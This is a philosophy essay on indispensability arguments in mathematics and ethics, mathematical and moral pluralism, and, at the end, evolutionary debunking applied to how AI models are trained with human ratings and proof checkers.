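Field's program faces serious difficulties. Newton's theory is not our best theory of gravity, and the philosopher David Malament doubted that Field's method would work for quantum mechanics. The mathematics of quantum mechanics describes the possible states of a system, and a nominalist may be as unwilling to believe in merely possible states as in numbers. Field also needs as many points of space as there are real numbers, although he can say that these points are part of the physical world.

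Other nominalists think Field took on unnecessary work. Joseph Melia argued that we can use ordinary physics and then take back the part about numbers, much as someone can say that the whole family came to dinner, except Grandma. Realists may reply that we cannot take back something that is part of the explanation.

### The cicadas

Alan Baker (2005) supplied the example that philosophers now discuss most. Periodical cicadas in North America spend 13 or 17 years underground, depending on the species, then emerge together, mate and die within weeks. Both numbers are prime. Biologists have suggested that these cycles helped cicadas avoid predators with cycles of their own, or avoid interbreeding with other cicadas. Baker's explanation of the 17-year cycle, told here in terms of predators, runs roughly as follows:

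1. Cicadas benefit from a cycle that rarely coincides with the cycles of their predators. (biological)
2. A prime cycle coincides least often with shorter cycles. (mathematical)
3. Conditions where these cicadas live limit them to cycles of 14 to 18 years. (biological)
4. So they are likely to evolve a 17-year cycle.

If cicadas and predators emerge together one summer, the time until they next do so is the lowest common multiple of their cycles. For predators with cycles of two to six years, the gaps in years are:

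| Cicada cycle | 2-year predator | 3-year | 4-year | 5-year | 6-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 28 | 70 | 42 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 80 | 48 |
| **17** | 34 | 51 | 68 | 85 | 102 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 18 |

The 17-year cycle gives the longest gap in every column except the one for the five-year predator, where the 18-year cycle gives a slightly longer one. Both kinds of cicada would meet that predator at every fifth emergence. The same reasoning favors a 13-year cycle if the possible cycles run from 12 to 15 years.

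Baker argues that the mathematics is part of this explanation. We believe in electrons by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a claim because it best explains what we observe. He thinks we should believe in numbers for the same reason.

Nominalists reply that the numbers only index, or label, physical facts. If a child is ill because her temperature is 40 degrees Celsius, the heat makes her ill, and we could also call it 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Chris Daly and Simon Langford apply this to the cicadas. Seventeen years is 204 months, and 204 is not prime, but the cicadas live just as long whichever unit we use. Baker can answer that the year is not an arbitrary unit here, because cicadas emerge at a particular season and their predators presumably do too.

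This is a good answer, but it does not show that the explanation needs numbers as well as years. We could cut one set of sticks to represent 17 years and another to represent four, lay each set end to end, and see where the ends line up. Every entry in the table describes a physical fact of this kind, which we could state in a long formula without numbers. The theorem gives the general reason why prime cycles do well, which the sticks don't. Philosophers had the same dispute about lions and berries, and it is no easier to settle here. The cicadas are good evidence that we need mathematics to *state* some explanations in a general form, but weaker evidence that abstract objects are part of what explains the insects' behavior.

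*The Enhanced Enhanced Indispensability Argument* applies the inference at a higher level by asking why our best theories need mathematics at all. It proposes that mathematics establishes the dependence relations that underlie explanations. A nominalist will say that we need mathematics only because our minds are too limited to do without shortcuts.

### From explanation to deliberation

This kind of argument is harder to make for morality, because Harman seems to have shown that we do not need moral facts to explain what we observe. Roberts disagrees. In *Explanatory Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics and Philosophy of Mathematics* (in *Explanation in Ethics and Mathematics*, edited by Uri Leibowitz and Neil Sinclair, 2016), she defends the view that irreducibly evaluative properties do help to explain things.

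If we say that people revolted because their government was unjust, an opponent can cite the taxes and the beatings instead. The usual reply is that injustice takes many forms, so an explanation that cites injustice covers more revolts. But Faraci (2018), in a review of the collection, points out that most of the proposed examples concern how people think or behave. An opponent can then say that people revolted because they *believed* the government was unjust, and that explanation is just as general. Harman made the same point about the children who burn the cat.

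Enoch therefore tries another route. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he argues that irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation rather than to explanation. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the version in Enoch's later book roughly like this:

1. If something is indispensable to a project that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
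2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberating.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

In Enoch's sense, something is indispensable to a project if, without it, we would lose much of our reason to pursue the project. Sleep is not indispensable to science in this sense, because although scientists need sleep to work, it is not part of what makes the work worth doing.

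Enoch supports step 1 with an account of justification that he developed with Schechter. We trust our senses, our memory and inference to the best explanation, but we cannot defend any of these without relying on it or on something equally basic. Enoch and Schechter ask why we may trust these methods but not, say, tea leaves. They answer that we cannot rationally give up trying to understand the world, and that we have no chance of understanding it without inference to the best explanation. This method may fail, since good explanations might not tend to be true, but then nothing else would have worked either. Enoch thinks we should treat the commitments of deliberation the same way and challenges his opponents to find a relevant difference.

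Enoch's example for step 3 is someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. She is trying to make the right choice, and this feels different from taking one of many identical cereal boxes off a shelf. Enoch thinks that trying to make the right choice commits her to there being reasons that she can discover and did not invent.

### Are desires enough?

Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, describes a more ordinary decision. He has to drive to Scotland on Christmas Day, when only petrol stations will be open, and he dislikes the food they sell. He has bread at home and some chicken that will soon go off, so he decides to make sandwiches. He seems to need only some facts and his own desires to reach this decision.

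Enoch answers that desires alone would leave the choice arbitrary, since when we deliberate we know that they are "merely our desires". Lenman replies that some desires are arbitrary and others are not. A man who switches on radios from an isolated urge, with no interest in hearing anything, acts arbitrarily. Albert's choice to switch on the radio to hear Bach's Mass in B Minor is not arbitrary, because he loves the music, he has a free hour, and listening to it fits the kind of life he wants. He can test each of his desires against thousands of others.

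Lenman invents the word "schmeliberation" for thinking that aims to serve our deepest concerns and ignores irreducibly normative truths. It can go well or badly, and he says it feels just like deliberation. He imagines a convinced realist who loses his belief in such truths after reading critics of realism. The man would still care about the same things, so he would keep making decisions much as before.

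Enoch anticipated this difficulty. The more he builds into deliberation, the more plausible it is that deliberation requires normative truths, but the less plausible it is that we cannot rationally give it up. Lenman accepts that we cannot stop deliberating without giving up living, but only if "deliberating" is understood loosely enough to include schmeliberation.

He is convincing about the sandwiches, but choosing a career is a harder case because someone may ask whether the life she wants is worth wanting. If she means only whether it fits her other concerns, she can answer as Street's constructivist would. If she thinks that all her concerns might fit together and still be worthless, she seems to presuppose a truth independent of them. But Enoch then has to show that she would be irrational to stop asking this question, which is much harder than showing that she has to choose a career.

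Even if she does presuppose such a truth, she may need only the *belief* in it. If there were no normative truths but she was sure that there were, she would compare law with philosophy just as carefully and might be just as happy with the result. Enoch can reply that his argument concerns what she is justified in believing, and that she cannot sincerely look for the right answer while thinking that there is none. He can add that scientists are in the same position, since they might be looking for explanations where there are none. The argument then depends on whether needing a belief is a reason to think it true.

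### Is the need for a belief evidence for it?

In McPherson and Plunkett's *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, a woman called Hallie believes that she sings exactly like Steve Perry of the band Journey. She doesn't, and her friends have told her so. A demon then tells her that it will torture every sentient creature if she gives up the belief. Hallie now has an overwhelming practical reason to keep her belief, but she still has no evidence for it.

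McPherson and Plunkett conclude that what makes a source of belief a source of evidence must include some positive connection with the truth. They leave open what the connection is. For example, the source might be reliable, or someone who uses it might only be pursuing the truth responsibly. They argue that Enoch's account fails this test because it appeals to our need for a method to explain why we may trust it.

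Two of their cases illustrate the problem. Sally is an ordinary person, and Sparky is an artificial mind that receives everything Sally sees and hears. Sparky has an identical memory, reasons in the same way and reaches the same moral conclusions on the same grounds, but cannot deliberate about what to do. On Enoch's account, Sally has some justification that Sparky lacks for believing in normative truths, even though she knows nothing relevant that Sparky doesn't.

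In the other case, Marjorie has strong but misleading evidence that scientists intervene whenever she makes a decision and stop it from affecting what she does. She would have little reason to deliberate unless she believed that her decisions might make a difference. If needing this belief justified it, she would have to weigh her need against her evidence. McPherson and Plunkett find this implausible, because observation should settle what causes what.

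A defender of Enoch might reply that deliberation is connected with the truth, since his third-factor explanation implies that evolution made us roughly reliable about value. McPherson and Plunkett answer that his account of why the belief is justified does not use this connection. Lutz (2021), in *In Defense of Deliberative Indispensability*, thinks that the existing criticisms all miss the core of Enoch's argument. According to Kelley, Lutz rejects the demand for a connection with truth because of people whom a demon deceives all their lives. Such people seem justified in trusting their eyes, although the beliefs they form that way are false. This is a problem for anyone who thinks justification requires reliability, but McPherson and Plunkett can say that the victims are still pursuing the truth responsibly.

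Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, accepts the demand and tries to meet it ("zetetic" means concerned with inquiry). Kelley argues that, for creatures like us, deliberation is part of inquiring successfully. Someone who wants to know where to buy lion's mane mushrooms, for example, may have to decide how to get to the market and what to do if an accident blocks the road. So if we need to believe in normative truths to deliberate, we also need to believe in them to find out the truth about other things. Kelley adds that the methods inquiry depends on in this way are probably reliable. If one were unreliable, we would usually notice and stop trusting it, and our inquiries would suffer, but many of our inquiries succeed.

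This improves on Enoch's account, but Lenman's objection still applies, since a mushroom hunter seems to need only a desire for mushrooms and a bus timetable. Kelley also allows exceptions for cases where we could not know that a method was unreliable. Belief in irreducibly normative truths looks like one of these exceptions, because such truths cause nothing and being wrong about them would never make a trip to the market fail.

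### Does the analogy with science hold?

Worsnip grants Enoch's account of justified methods but finds a gap in the argument. Scientists use inference to the best explanation when they conclude that there are electrons because electrons best explain what they observe. Making such inferences is part of explaining things, so if we cannot give up explaining, we cannot give up the method. The corresponding inference in Enoch's argument is "deliberation presupposes normative truths, so there are some". Nobody makes this inference when deciding, for example, whether to study law. Philosophers make it when they argue about realism, which anyone may rationally stop doing.

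In correspondence with Worsnip, Enoch suggested that the indispensable method might be normative reasoning itself, and he acknowledged that this would be a major change to his argument. Worsnip replies that normative reasoning leads to conclusions like "I should help a friend who is in pain." If the method is justified, so are these conclusions, but many antirealists already accept them. Street, for example, denies only that their truth is independent of our attitudes.

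Kelley answers Worsnip by reading Enoch's condition more loosely. A method meets the looser condition if people would lose much of their reason to deliberate by giving up the beliefs it supports, even if they don't use the method while they deliberate. This may save the analogy, but Lenman disputes that we would lose that reason.

Two other chapters in Leibowitz and Sinclair's collection compare Enoch's argument with the mathematical indispensability argument it is modelled on. Leng objects that Enoch's argument for normative truths relies on a normative premise, that we ought not to give up deliberating. Faraci thinks Enoch answers her successfully. In any case, Street can hardly object to the premise for being normative, because she believes there are truths about what we ought to do.

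Baker argues that the comparison may favor Enoch. Most philosophers now reject Quine's holism, and without it we have to ask whether we can rationally give up the particular projects that require mathematics. We can rationally take no interest in cicadas, but if Enoch is right about deliberation, every decision we make presupposes normative truths. Enoch welcomes this point in *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics* (2016), emphasizing that his argument does not need holism and is in some respects safer than the usual arguments in mathematics.

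### Justified beliefs and reliable beliefs

If both arguments succeed, we have good reason to believe in numbers and in normative truths. But given Clarke-Doane's distinction between justification and reliability, we still have to explain why our beliefs about them are mostly true. People knew that 17 is prime long before anyone used this fact to explain an insect's life cycle, so that later use does not explain how they came to be right.

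A realist might hope that science explains the reliability of our mathematical beliefs in another way. If mathematicians corrected their axioms whenever a prediction failed, as physicists correct their theories, then experience might have led them toward the truth. But if mathematics is conservative, as many realists also believe, even a false mathematical theory will never lead from true premises about physical objects to a false conclusion about them, so failed predictions would not reveal its falsity. When a prediction fails, scientists usually blame the physical theory or apply different mathematics. They do not conclude that mathematicians were wrong about numbers.

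The gap is wider in the case of deliberation. Enoch's argument supports, at most, the belief that there are *some* irreducibly normative truths, but no belief about which ones they are. It gives someone who concludes that she should become a lawyer no assurance that she is right. Enoch and Schechter's account requires only that success be possible, not likely. Street's lion-like people deliberate too, so they could use Enoch's argument exactly as we can, and they would be equally justified in believing that there are truths about what to do. The argument therefore cannot explain why our values, rather than theirs, match those truths.

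Both arguments can still help realists. If Enoch is right, we have a reason to believe in normative truths even if they explain nothing, though not a reason to hold any particular moral belief. But neither argument reduces the coincidence that troubles Street and Field, and Field meant his challenge to undermine even beliefs we have good reason to hold.

Enoch accepts something similar. Kelley notes that, on Enoch's view, evidence that a method is unreliable can take away the justification that our need for it provides. Suppose a sailor in thick fog has only an old compass to steer by. It may be reasonable for her to trust it, since she has to steer somehow. If she then learns that the needle is brass, which does not respond to the earth's magnetism, she needs a compass as much as before, but she no longer has any reason to believe that she is heading north.

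## If every consistent theory is true: pluralism in mathematics and morality

Some mathematical realists cannot explain how mathematicians could have found the one correct theory of sets, so they answer Field's challenge by denying that only one is correct. If every consistent theory of sets is true, mathematicians will have found a true one as long as theirs is consistent.

Balaguer (1995), in *A Platonist Epistemology*, defends the best-known version of this answer, which he calls full-blooded platonism and later also plenitudinous platonism. On this view, every logically possible mathematical object exists. So every consistent mathematical theory, that is, every one that implies no contradiction, truly describes some part of mathematical reality.

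Field illustrates his challenge with a remote village in Nepal. Balaguer agrees that nobody could know about the village without some connection to it. But if every possible village existed, we would only have to imagine one, and our beliefs would be true of the village that fitted them. He thinks mathematical knowledge works like this:

1. People can tell that certain theories are consistent without any contact with mathematical objects.
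2. Mathematicians use this ability in choosing theories, so the theories they accept are usually consistent.
3. Every consistent mathematical theory truly describes some part of mathematical reality.
4. So the theories mathematicians accept usually describe some part of mathematical reality truly.

Most mathematicians have never considered step 3, so they may seem to be right only by luck. Balaguer replies that Field's comparison with eyesight demands no more than this, since people see accurately without knowing anything about light. A critic may object that this makes explanation too easy, because someone who assumed that the standard theory of sets is true could "explain" in the same way why those who accept it are right. Balaguer points out that his assumption concerns only how much exists, and that it describes a method that works for any theory. This is an advantage over Enoch's third-factor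 explanation, which must assume one of the moral beliefs in dispute, but it gives us no reason to believe step 3. Balaguer does not try to prove step 3 in this paper, and in *How to Be an Anti-Platonist* he defends an error theory, on which there are no mathematical objects for our theories to describe.

### The parallel postulate and the continuum hypothesis

Most people already accept something like pluralism about geometry. Suppose two straight lines cross a third, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°. According to Euclid's parallel postulate, the two lines will meet on that side if we extend them far enough. In hyperbolic geometry, some such lines never meet.

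A map shows how this is possible. The inside of a circle represents the whole hyperbolic plane, and the circle's chords represent straight lines. The horizontal and vertical diameters cross at 90°. Another chord crosses the horizontal diameter halfway between the center and the right-hand edge, and leans slightly to the left as it rises, so that it makes an angle of less than 90° with that diameter. By Euclid's postulate, this chord and the vertical diameter should meet somewhere above the horizontal. But if the lean is slight enough, they would meet only outside the circle, where the hyperbolic plane has no points.

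In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane says we can sensibly ask which geometry describes physical space. But he thinks that asking whether the parallel postulate is true as a matter of pure mathematics can teach us only which kind of lines we were talking about, and pluralists say the same about sets.

Their main example is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, than natural numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, cannot refute this claim if they are consistent, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either.

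Cohen's method, called forcing, adds new sets to a collection that already satisfies the axioms. We can write real numbers as endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose someone outside the collection can put all the sequences in it into a numbered list. She then builds a new sequence in stages, choosing enough digits to make it differ from the first sequence on the list, then enough to make it differ from the second, and so on. Each stage fixes only finitely many digits, so she always has more to choose, and the finished sequence differs from every sequence in the collection. If it also meets all the other requirements of this kind that the collection can express, she can add it, and everything she can construct from it, without violating the axioms.

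A mathematician can make the continuum hypothesis false by adding enough sequences at once to a universe of sets, which creates a set larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. A different extension will make the hypothesis true again. According to *Formalism 25* (2025), the set theorist Joel David Hamkins sees the hypothesis as a switch that we can turn on and off by moving between universes of sets.

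### Hamkins's multiverse

Hamkins (2011), in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, argues that all these universes exist, each with its own concept of set. He contrasts this with the universe view, on which there is a single universe of all sets and the continuum hypothesis is either true or false in it. Hamkins considers himself a realist because he thinks the many universes exist just as independently as the single universe was supposed to. He also allows that we may prefer some universes to others.

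Hamkins's main argument appeals to the experience of set theorists, who spend much of their time constructing universes and working inside them. On the universe view, the one true universe already contains every set, so any apparent extension of it is an illusion. Hamkins compares this attitude to the old suspicion of the square root of −1. No real number squares to −1, but mathematicians who calculated with its square root anyway were discovering the complex numbers.

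Hamkins concludes that our detailed knowledge of which set-theoretic universes satisfy the continuum hypothesis, and which don't, is already the answer to it. Set theorists once hoped to find a new, obviously true axiom that would settle the matter. He thinks this can't happen now, because they have too much experience working in both kinds of universe to accept that one kind is imaginary.

The argument from experience is weaker than it looks. Clarke-Doane, in *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem*, points out that even if the universes exist, they cannot have caused set theorists' experience of them. Someone who believes in a single universe can also say that set theorists have been studying small collections inside it, such as the one in the forcing example. The comparison with complex numbers is also imperfect, because we can represent every complex number as a pair of real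 numbers, whereas Hamkins admits that no universe contains a full copy of its own forcing extensions.

### What a larger reality would explain

The better argument for pluralism is that it answers the reliability challenge, but whether it does depends on what the challenge requires. Clarke-Doane notes that if Field wants a causal connection between mathematicians and sets, pluralists are no better off than anyone else, since many universes of sets affect our brains no more than one does. The same is true if Field wants the mathematical facts to explain our beliefs in some other way. Korman and Locke think we should suspend beliefs that have no explanatory connection with their subject, so they have no reason to be more lenient toward pluralists.

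Clarke-Doane thinks pluralism helps only if the challenge is to show that our beliefs are safe. Set theorists could easily have accepted different axioms. Hamkins imagines that the founders of set theory had adopted the principle that a smaller set always has fewer subsets than a larger one, which ZFC does not settle for infinite sets. In that case, mathematicians might now regard any universe where the principle fails as a curiosity. On the universe view, they could easily have had false beliefs about sets, whereas on the pluralist view they would have had true beliefs about other sets.

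This gives pluralists an advantage only if mathematicians could not easily have accepted *inconsistent* axioms. Clarke-Doane finds this plausible but unproven. If Schechter is right, natural selection gave us reliable rules of deduction, and mathematicians apply them with unusual care. They have also tended to discover contradictions quickly. For example, early set theorists assumed that every condition defines a set, until Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. But someone who can follow every step of a proof may still be unable to tell whether a theory is free of contradictions, because the shortest proof of one might be too long for anybody to find.

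Beall (1999), in *From full blooded platonism to really full blooded platonism*, argues that if Balaguer's view answers the challenge, so does a view that also admits the objects of inconsistent theories. On that view, mathematicians would not even have to avoid contradictions to be right. We can always make error harder by believing in more objects, so a view's making us reliable can't be enough reason to accept it.

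### Talking about the right structure

The woman in Lisbon from the earlier example has firm opinions about a Norwegian school's lunches. If every possible series of lunches were served at some school, her opinions would be true of one of those schools. She would still be wrong about the school in Norway, which is the one she meant.

Clarke-Doane thinks pluralists need to add that mathematicians who accept different axioms are talking about different things. Otherwise, mathematicians could still be wrong about sets. His example is the axiom of choice. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets that do not overlap, some set contains exactly one member of each. Suppose there are also "shmets", which are like sets except that they violate the axiom. If mathematicians came to reject the axiom, they might be right about shmets, or they might still be talking about sets and be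 wrong.

Balaguer gives a fuller account in *Mathematical Pluralism and Platonism* (2017). He says a mathematical sentence is true only if it is true of the structures we intend to talk about, those that fit our full conception of the subject. In some fields the axioms are the whole conception, so any structure that satisfies them counts as intended. But people had an idea of the natural numbers long before anyone wrote axioms for them. "2 + 2 = 5" may be true of some strange structure, but it is false of the numbers we have in mind. Our conception of sets may be less precise. If it does not decide the continuum hypothesis, the hypothesis will be true of some of the structures we intend and false of others.

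This seems a sensible way to allow for mathematical mistakes. Mathematicians then have to know what their own conceptions imply, but this is less mysterious than knowing about a remote realm.

### Is consistency plural too?

The most serious difficulty for pluralists is that claims about consistency are themselves mathematical. Gödel found a way to assign a number to every formula and every proof. The claim that arithmetic is consistent then becomes a claim about numbers, that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the usual axioms, which logicians call Peano arithmetic, or PA. Gödel also proved that PA cannot prove this claim, Con(PA), unless PA is inconsistent. We can therefore add its negation without creating a contradiction:

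*If PA is consistent, then PA + not-Con(PA) is also consistent.*

By step 3 of Balaguer's argument, PA + not-Con(PA) truly describes some part of mathematical reality. But this theory seems to imply that PA is inconsistent. If PA is inconsistent, neither it nor any theory that includes it is true of anything.

This theory describes a kind of structure that contains all the ordinary numbers, followed by others that we could never reach by counting up from 0. One of these extra "numbers" encodes a "proof" of 0 = 1, but it has infinitely many steps, so it isn't really a proof. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane imagines a computer that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 and stops if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the computer will still be running after any ordinary number of minutes. In the strange structure it stops, but only after a number of minutes that no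 clock could reach.

A pluralist could say that the two sides mean different things by "proof" and "finite", and that both are right. But then it would not be an objective fact that ZFC is consistent, or that mathematicians are reliable because they choose consistent theories. Hamkins's pluralism seems to face this problem. Barton and Waxman, in *Is the radical multiverse view coherent?*, argue that his multiverse leaves it indeterminate what counts as a model of ZFC. To work out what the multiverse implies about arithmetic, *Arithmetical consequences of the set-theoretic multiverse* adopts a "divine perspective" outside it, from which it is clear what "finite" means.

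Clarke-Doane prefers to keep part of arithmetic objective. On his version of pluralism, a theory is true of its subject only if, whenever it implies that a search like the computer's will succeed, the search does succeed. PA + not-Con(PA) fails this test, because it implies that the computer will find a proof of 0 = 1. But set theory passes with or without the axiom of choice, if it passes at all, so pluralists can still say that both set theories are true.

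This makes the view coherent, but it means plenitude cannot explain why we are right about part of mathematics. Clarke-Doane replies that we could not easily have believed PA + not-Con(PA), since we would be accepting a theory while believing it to be inconsistent. That is plausible for this example, but it doesn't explain how we came to be right in general about which searches will succeed. Pluralists still need to explain our knowledge of elementary arithmetic and logic, perhaps with an evolutionary account like Schechter's.

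### Many moralities

A moral realist could also say that our moral beliefs describe one of many moral realities. There would then be many properties similar to that of being what one ought to do, all independent of our attitudes, and people with different moral views would be right about different ones. Street's lion-like people would be right about one of them when they judged that a male should kill his rival's offspring. This removes the coincidence that troubles her, because any consistent set of values selection might have given us would have been true of some moral reality.

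Clarke-Doane thinks moral pluralism may be easier to defend than mathematical pluralism. Mathematical pluralists have to believe in a vast number of sets, but moral pluralists have to believe only in familiar people and actions, and in many properties that actions can have. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, he suggests that some well-known realists are already pluralists. T. M. Scanlon, for instance, holds that a way of talking is true if it is well defined, coherent and consistent with other subjects, such as science.

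But moral pluralism leaves a practical question that mathematical pluralism does not. Once we know that the parallel postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, no question remains. The father at the flooded river can save either his daughter or two strangers' children. Suppose he learns that he *ought* to save his daughter and that he *ought\** to save the other two, where ought\* is an equally real property that conforms to utilitarianism. He still has to decide which way to swim because, as Clarke-Doane says, we can believe whatever theories we like but can do only one thing.

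He concludes that moral facts don't settle what to do, even if we know them all. He calls this the New Open Question Argument, after G. E. Moore, who had argued that someone can know everything about an act in non-moral terms and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane goes further, since his father can know that he ought to save his daughter and still wonder whether to. The argument also has a more formal version:

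1. Knowing both that he ought to save his daughter and that he ought\* to save the others does not settle what the father should do.
2. If knowing the first fact settled it, knowing both facts would settle it too.
3. So knowing that he ought to save his daughter does not settle it.

Even the word "should" in step 1 is too strong for Clarke-Doane, who would say only that the father has not settled *whether to* save her. Step 2 relies on the logical law that whatever follows from one premise also follows from that premise together with another. He admits that the law does not strictly apply, because a decision is not a proposition. This matters because new information often reopens a decision. Someone who knows that a restaurant is open may decide to eat there, then reconsider when she hears that a better one is open too. But a realist can reply that knowing what one ought to do all things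 considered is different, because that judgment already takes everything relevant into account. If so, learning about ought\* should not make the father reconsider.

### Does the practical question remain?

Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, examines this response. He defines a property called ought+, which is the same as ought except that nobody ever ought+ to help someone cross the street on a Thursday. This property exists if ought does, but it gives nobody a reason not to help on a Thursday. The mere existence of alternatives therefore does not show that our moral knowledge leaves any question open. Utilitarians and their opponents also agree that some acts maximize happiness and that others follow certain rules, but they disagree about which of these properties is rightness.

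Eklund thinks the puzzle is more serious if we consider a concept's normative role, the part it plays in deciding what to do. Imagine a community whose word "ought" guides their decisions just as ours guides us, but refers to a different property. Each community would be right about what it "ought" to do, in its own sense of the word. If we said we should follow our property because we ought to, they could say the same of theirs. A realist can answer that this is impossible, because any word with that role must refer to the same property. But then she is no longer a pluralist, and has to explain how evolved creatures came to be right about that property.

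She might say instead that one of the properties is metaphysically special, for example because it is more natural than the others. In reply, Eklund imagines two communities that use "tasty" for different foods, where the foods one community calls tasty all happen to contain a certain chemical element. This might make that community's word more natural, but it would not show that its members have better taste.

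Sarah McGrath, in *Starry, Starry "Right"* (2025), objects that facts can settle questions that are not themselves about facts, as when knowing what will happen settles what to expect. She suggests that when we deliberate, we consider the ordinary facts that give us reasons, and that moral theories explain why the right things to do are right. Clarke-Doane answers that even knowing what will happen does not logically imply what to expect. He agrees that someone deciding whether to save a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and within reach, and perhaps doesn't need to know that saving her would be good. But he thinks this makes the moral facts even less useful, since people could decide what to do without them.

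*Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) uses the argument against Timothy Williamson, whose book *Good as Usual* (2025) defends a straightforward realism about value. Williamson answers Street's argument about communities that use "good" for different properties by saying that both may still be expressing truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Clarke-Doane agrees, but says that this makes realism true without making it useful, because the two communities would agree about all the facts and still conflict over what to do.

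Perhaps the best reply for a realist is that settling what one ought to do *is* settling what to do. Someone who said "I ought to save her, but should I?" would not have decided what he ought to do. Clarke-Doane responds that if settling is a factual relation, there is another relation, settling\*, that connects decisions with ought\* instead, and the father must choose between settling and settling\*. This response seems less convincing than the original argument. As Eklund's ought+ showed, we can define an alternative to anything without making it a serious option, and settling\* may be such an alternative.

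Street's constructivism does not avoid the puzzle, because Clarke-Doane's argument applies to any view on which moral judgments state facts, including facts about our own values. If the father's reasons depend on what he would value in reflective equilibrium, he can still ask whether to act on those reasons or on some alternative. Expressivists such as Blackburn and Gibbard have a simpler answer. They think the father commits himself to saving his daughter when he concludes that he ought to, so he cannot reach that conclusion and leave the practical question open. Discovering that there are many moral realities would not settle the question for him, because he would still have to decide what to do about them.

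## AI models trained on human judgments and on checkable answers

Debunkers ask whether natural selection favored some of our ancestors' judgments because they were true or for some other reason. We can ask the same about a trained AI model's answers, because training also favors some answers over others. The difference is that people choose what to reward in training, while no one chose which judgments natural selection would favor.

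A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process obeys an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes between generations. For a trait we can read off the answers themselves, such as a confident tone, it is

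*change in the trait's average level* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* is how much of the trait an answer shows, and *ω* is the answer's probability after a round of training divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and a round of training makes each of these 1.2 times as probable and every other answer 0.8 times as probable. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%. It rises just as much if the developers rewarded accuracy and confident answers merely happened to be more accurate.

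Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint, and only correct answers earned a reward, whatever the hint said. If the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following hints this accurate earns more reward than guessing, which is right a quarter of the time. In Modal Security's terms, many of the model's correct answers were presumably unsafe, since it would have answered wrongly if the hint had been wrong. Rewarding a model only for true answers therefore does not ensure that it learns a reliable way of reaching them.

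### Rewards from human comparisons

Most moral questions have no answer key, so developers often ask people which of two answers is better. This works for tasks that are easier to judge than to perform. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, mention a system that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand such comparisons.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers train a reward model, which assigns a number *r* to each answer. They usually assume that

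*Pr*(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

In the flooded river case, answer A is that the father should save his daughter, and answer B is that he should save the two other children. If 80% of raters prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and training will make the model more likely to give answer A. The difference is the same whichever answer is morally right. If most of the raters were utilitarians and only 20% preferred A, it would be −1.39. Street's lion-like people could use the same formula to train a model that recommends killing a rival's offspring.

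It seems to follow from the formula that we can explain such a model's moral answers by citing what raters preferred, without assuming that the raters were right, though this is an inference rather than an experimental finding. The model is then in much the same position as Harman's observer of the burning cat. This does not make its answers unreliable, since a model may inherit whatever reliability its raters have, just as a pupil who copies a good teacher will usually be right. If Sterelny and Fraser are correct that some moral beliefs track facts about cooperation, a model that learns those beliefs from people will indirectly track the same facts.

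Raters also introduce errors. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that they are typically not experts in ethics and that formatting and apparent confidence influence them. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, adds that the length and style of an answer influence them too. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary from the philosophy research group MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither training on human feedback nor training on a written set of principles can sufficiently justify a model's answers where reasonable people disagree about morality.

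Researchers who test models' moral judgments face the same difficulty. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. A high score in such a study means that the model agrees with those people. Lazar's group has also tested whether models' preferences are consistent. The researchers wrote series of seven statements, each giving slightly more reason to choose it than the last, and checked whether models chose the later statements more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while one model trained only to predict text scored 10%. This consistency matters to a constructivist, but it would not show a realist that the model's values are correct.

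### Rewards from a proof checker

In mathematics, developers can train a model with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer. For example, mathematicians write proofs in the language Lean so that a computer can check every step. A model asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even might write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and derive that their sum is 2(*a* + *b*). Lean accepts this proof, but it would reject one with an invalid step, however confident the proof sounded and however many people liked it.

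The validity of the proofs therefore helps explain why training favored the model's way of producing them. Schechter wanted this kind of explanation for our own logical rules. Lean also checks more than the arithmetic test did. A model can choose the right letter on the arithmetic test by trusting a hint, but Lean accepts a proof only if its steps are valid.

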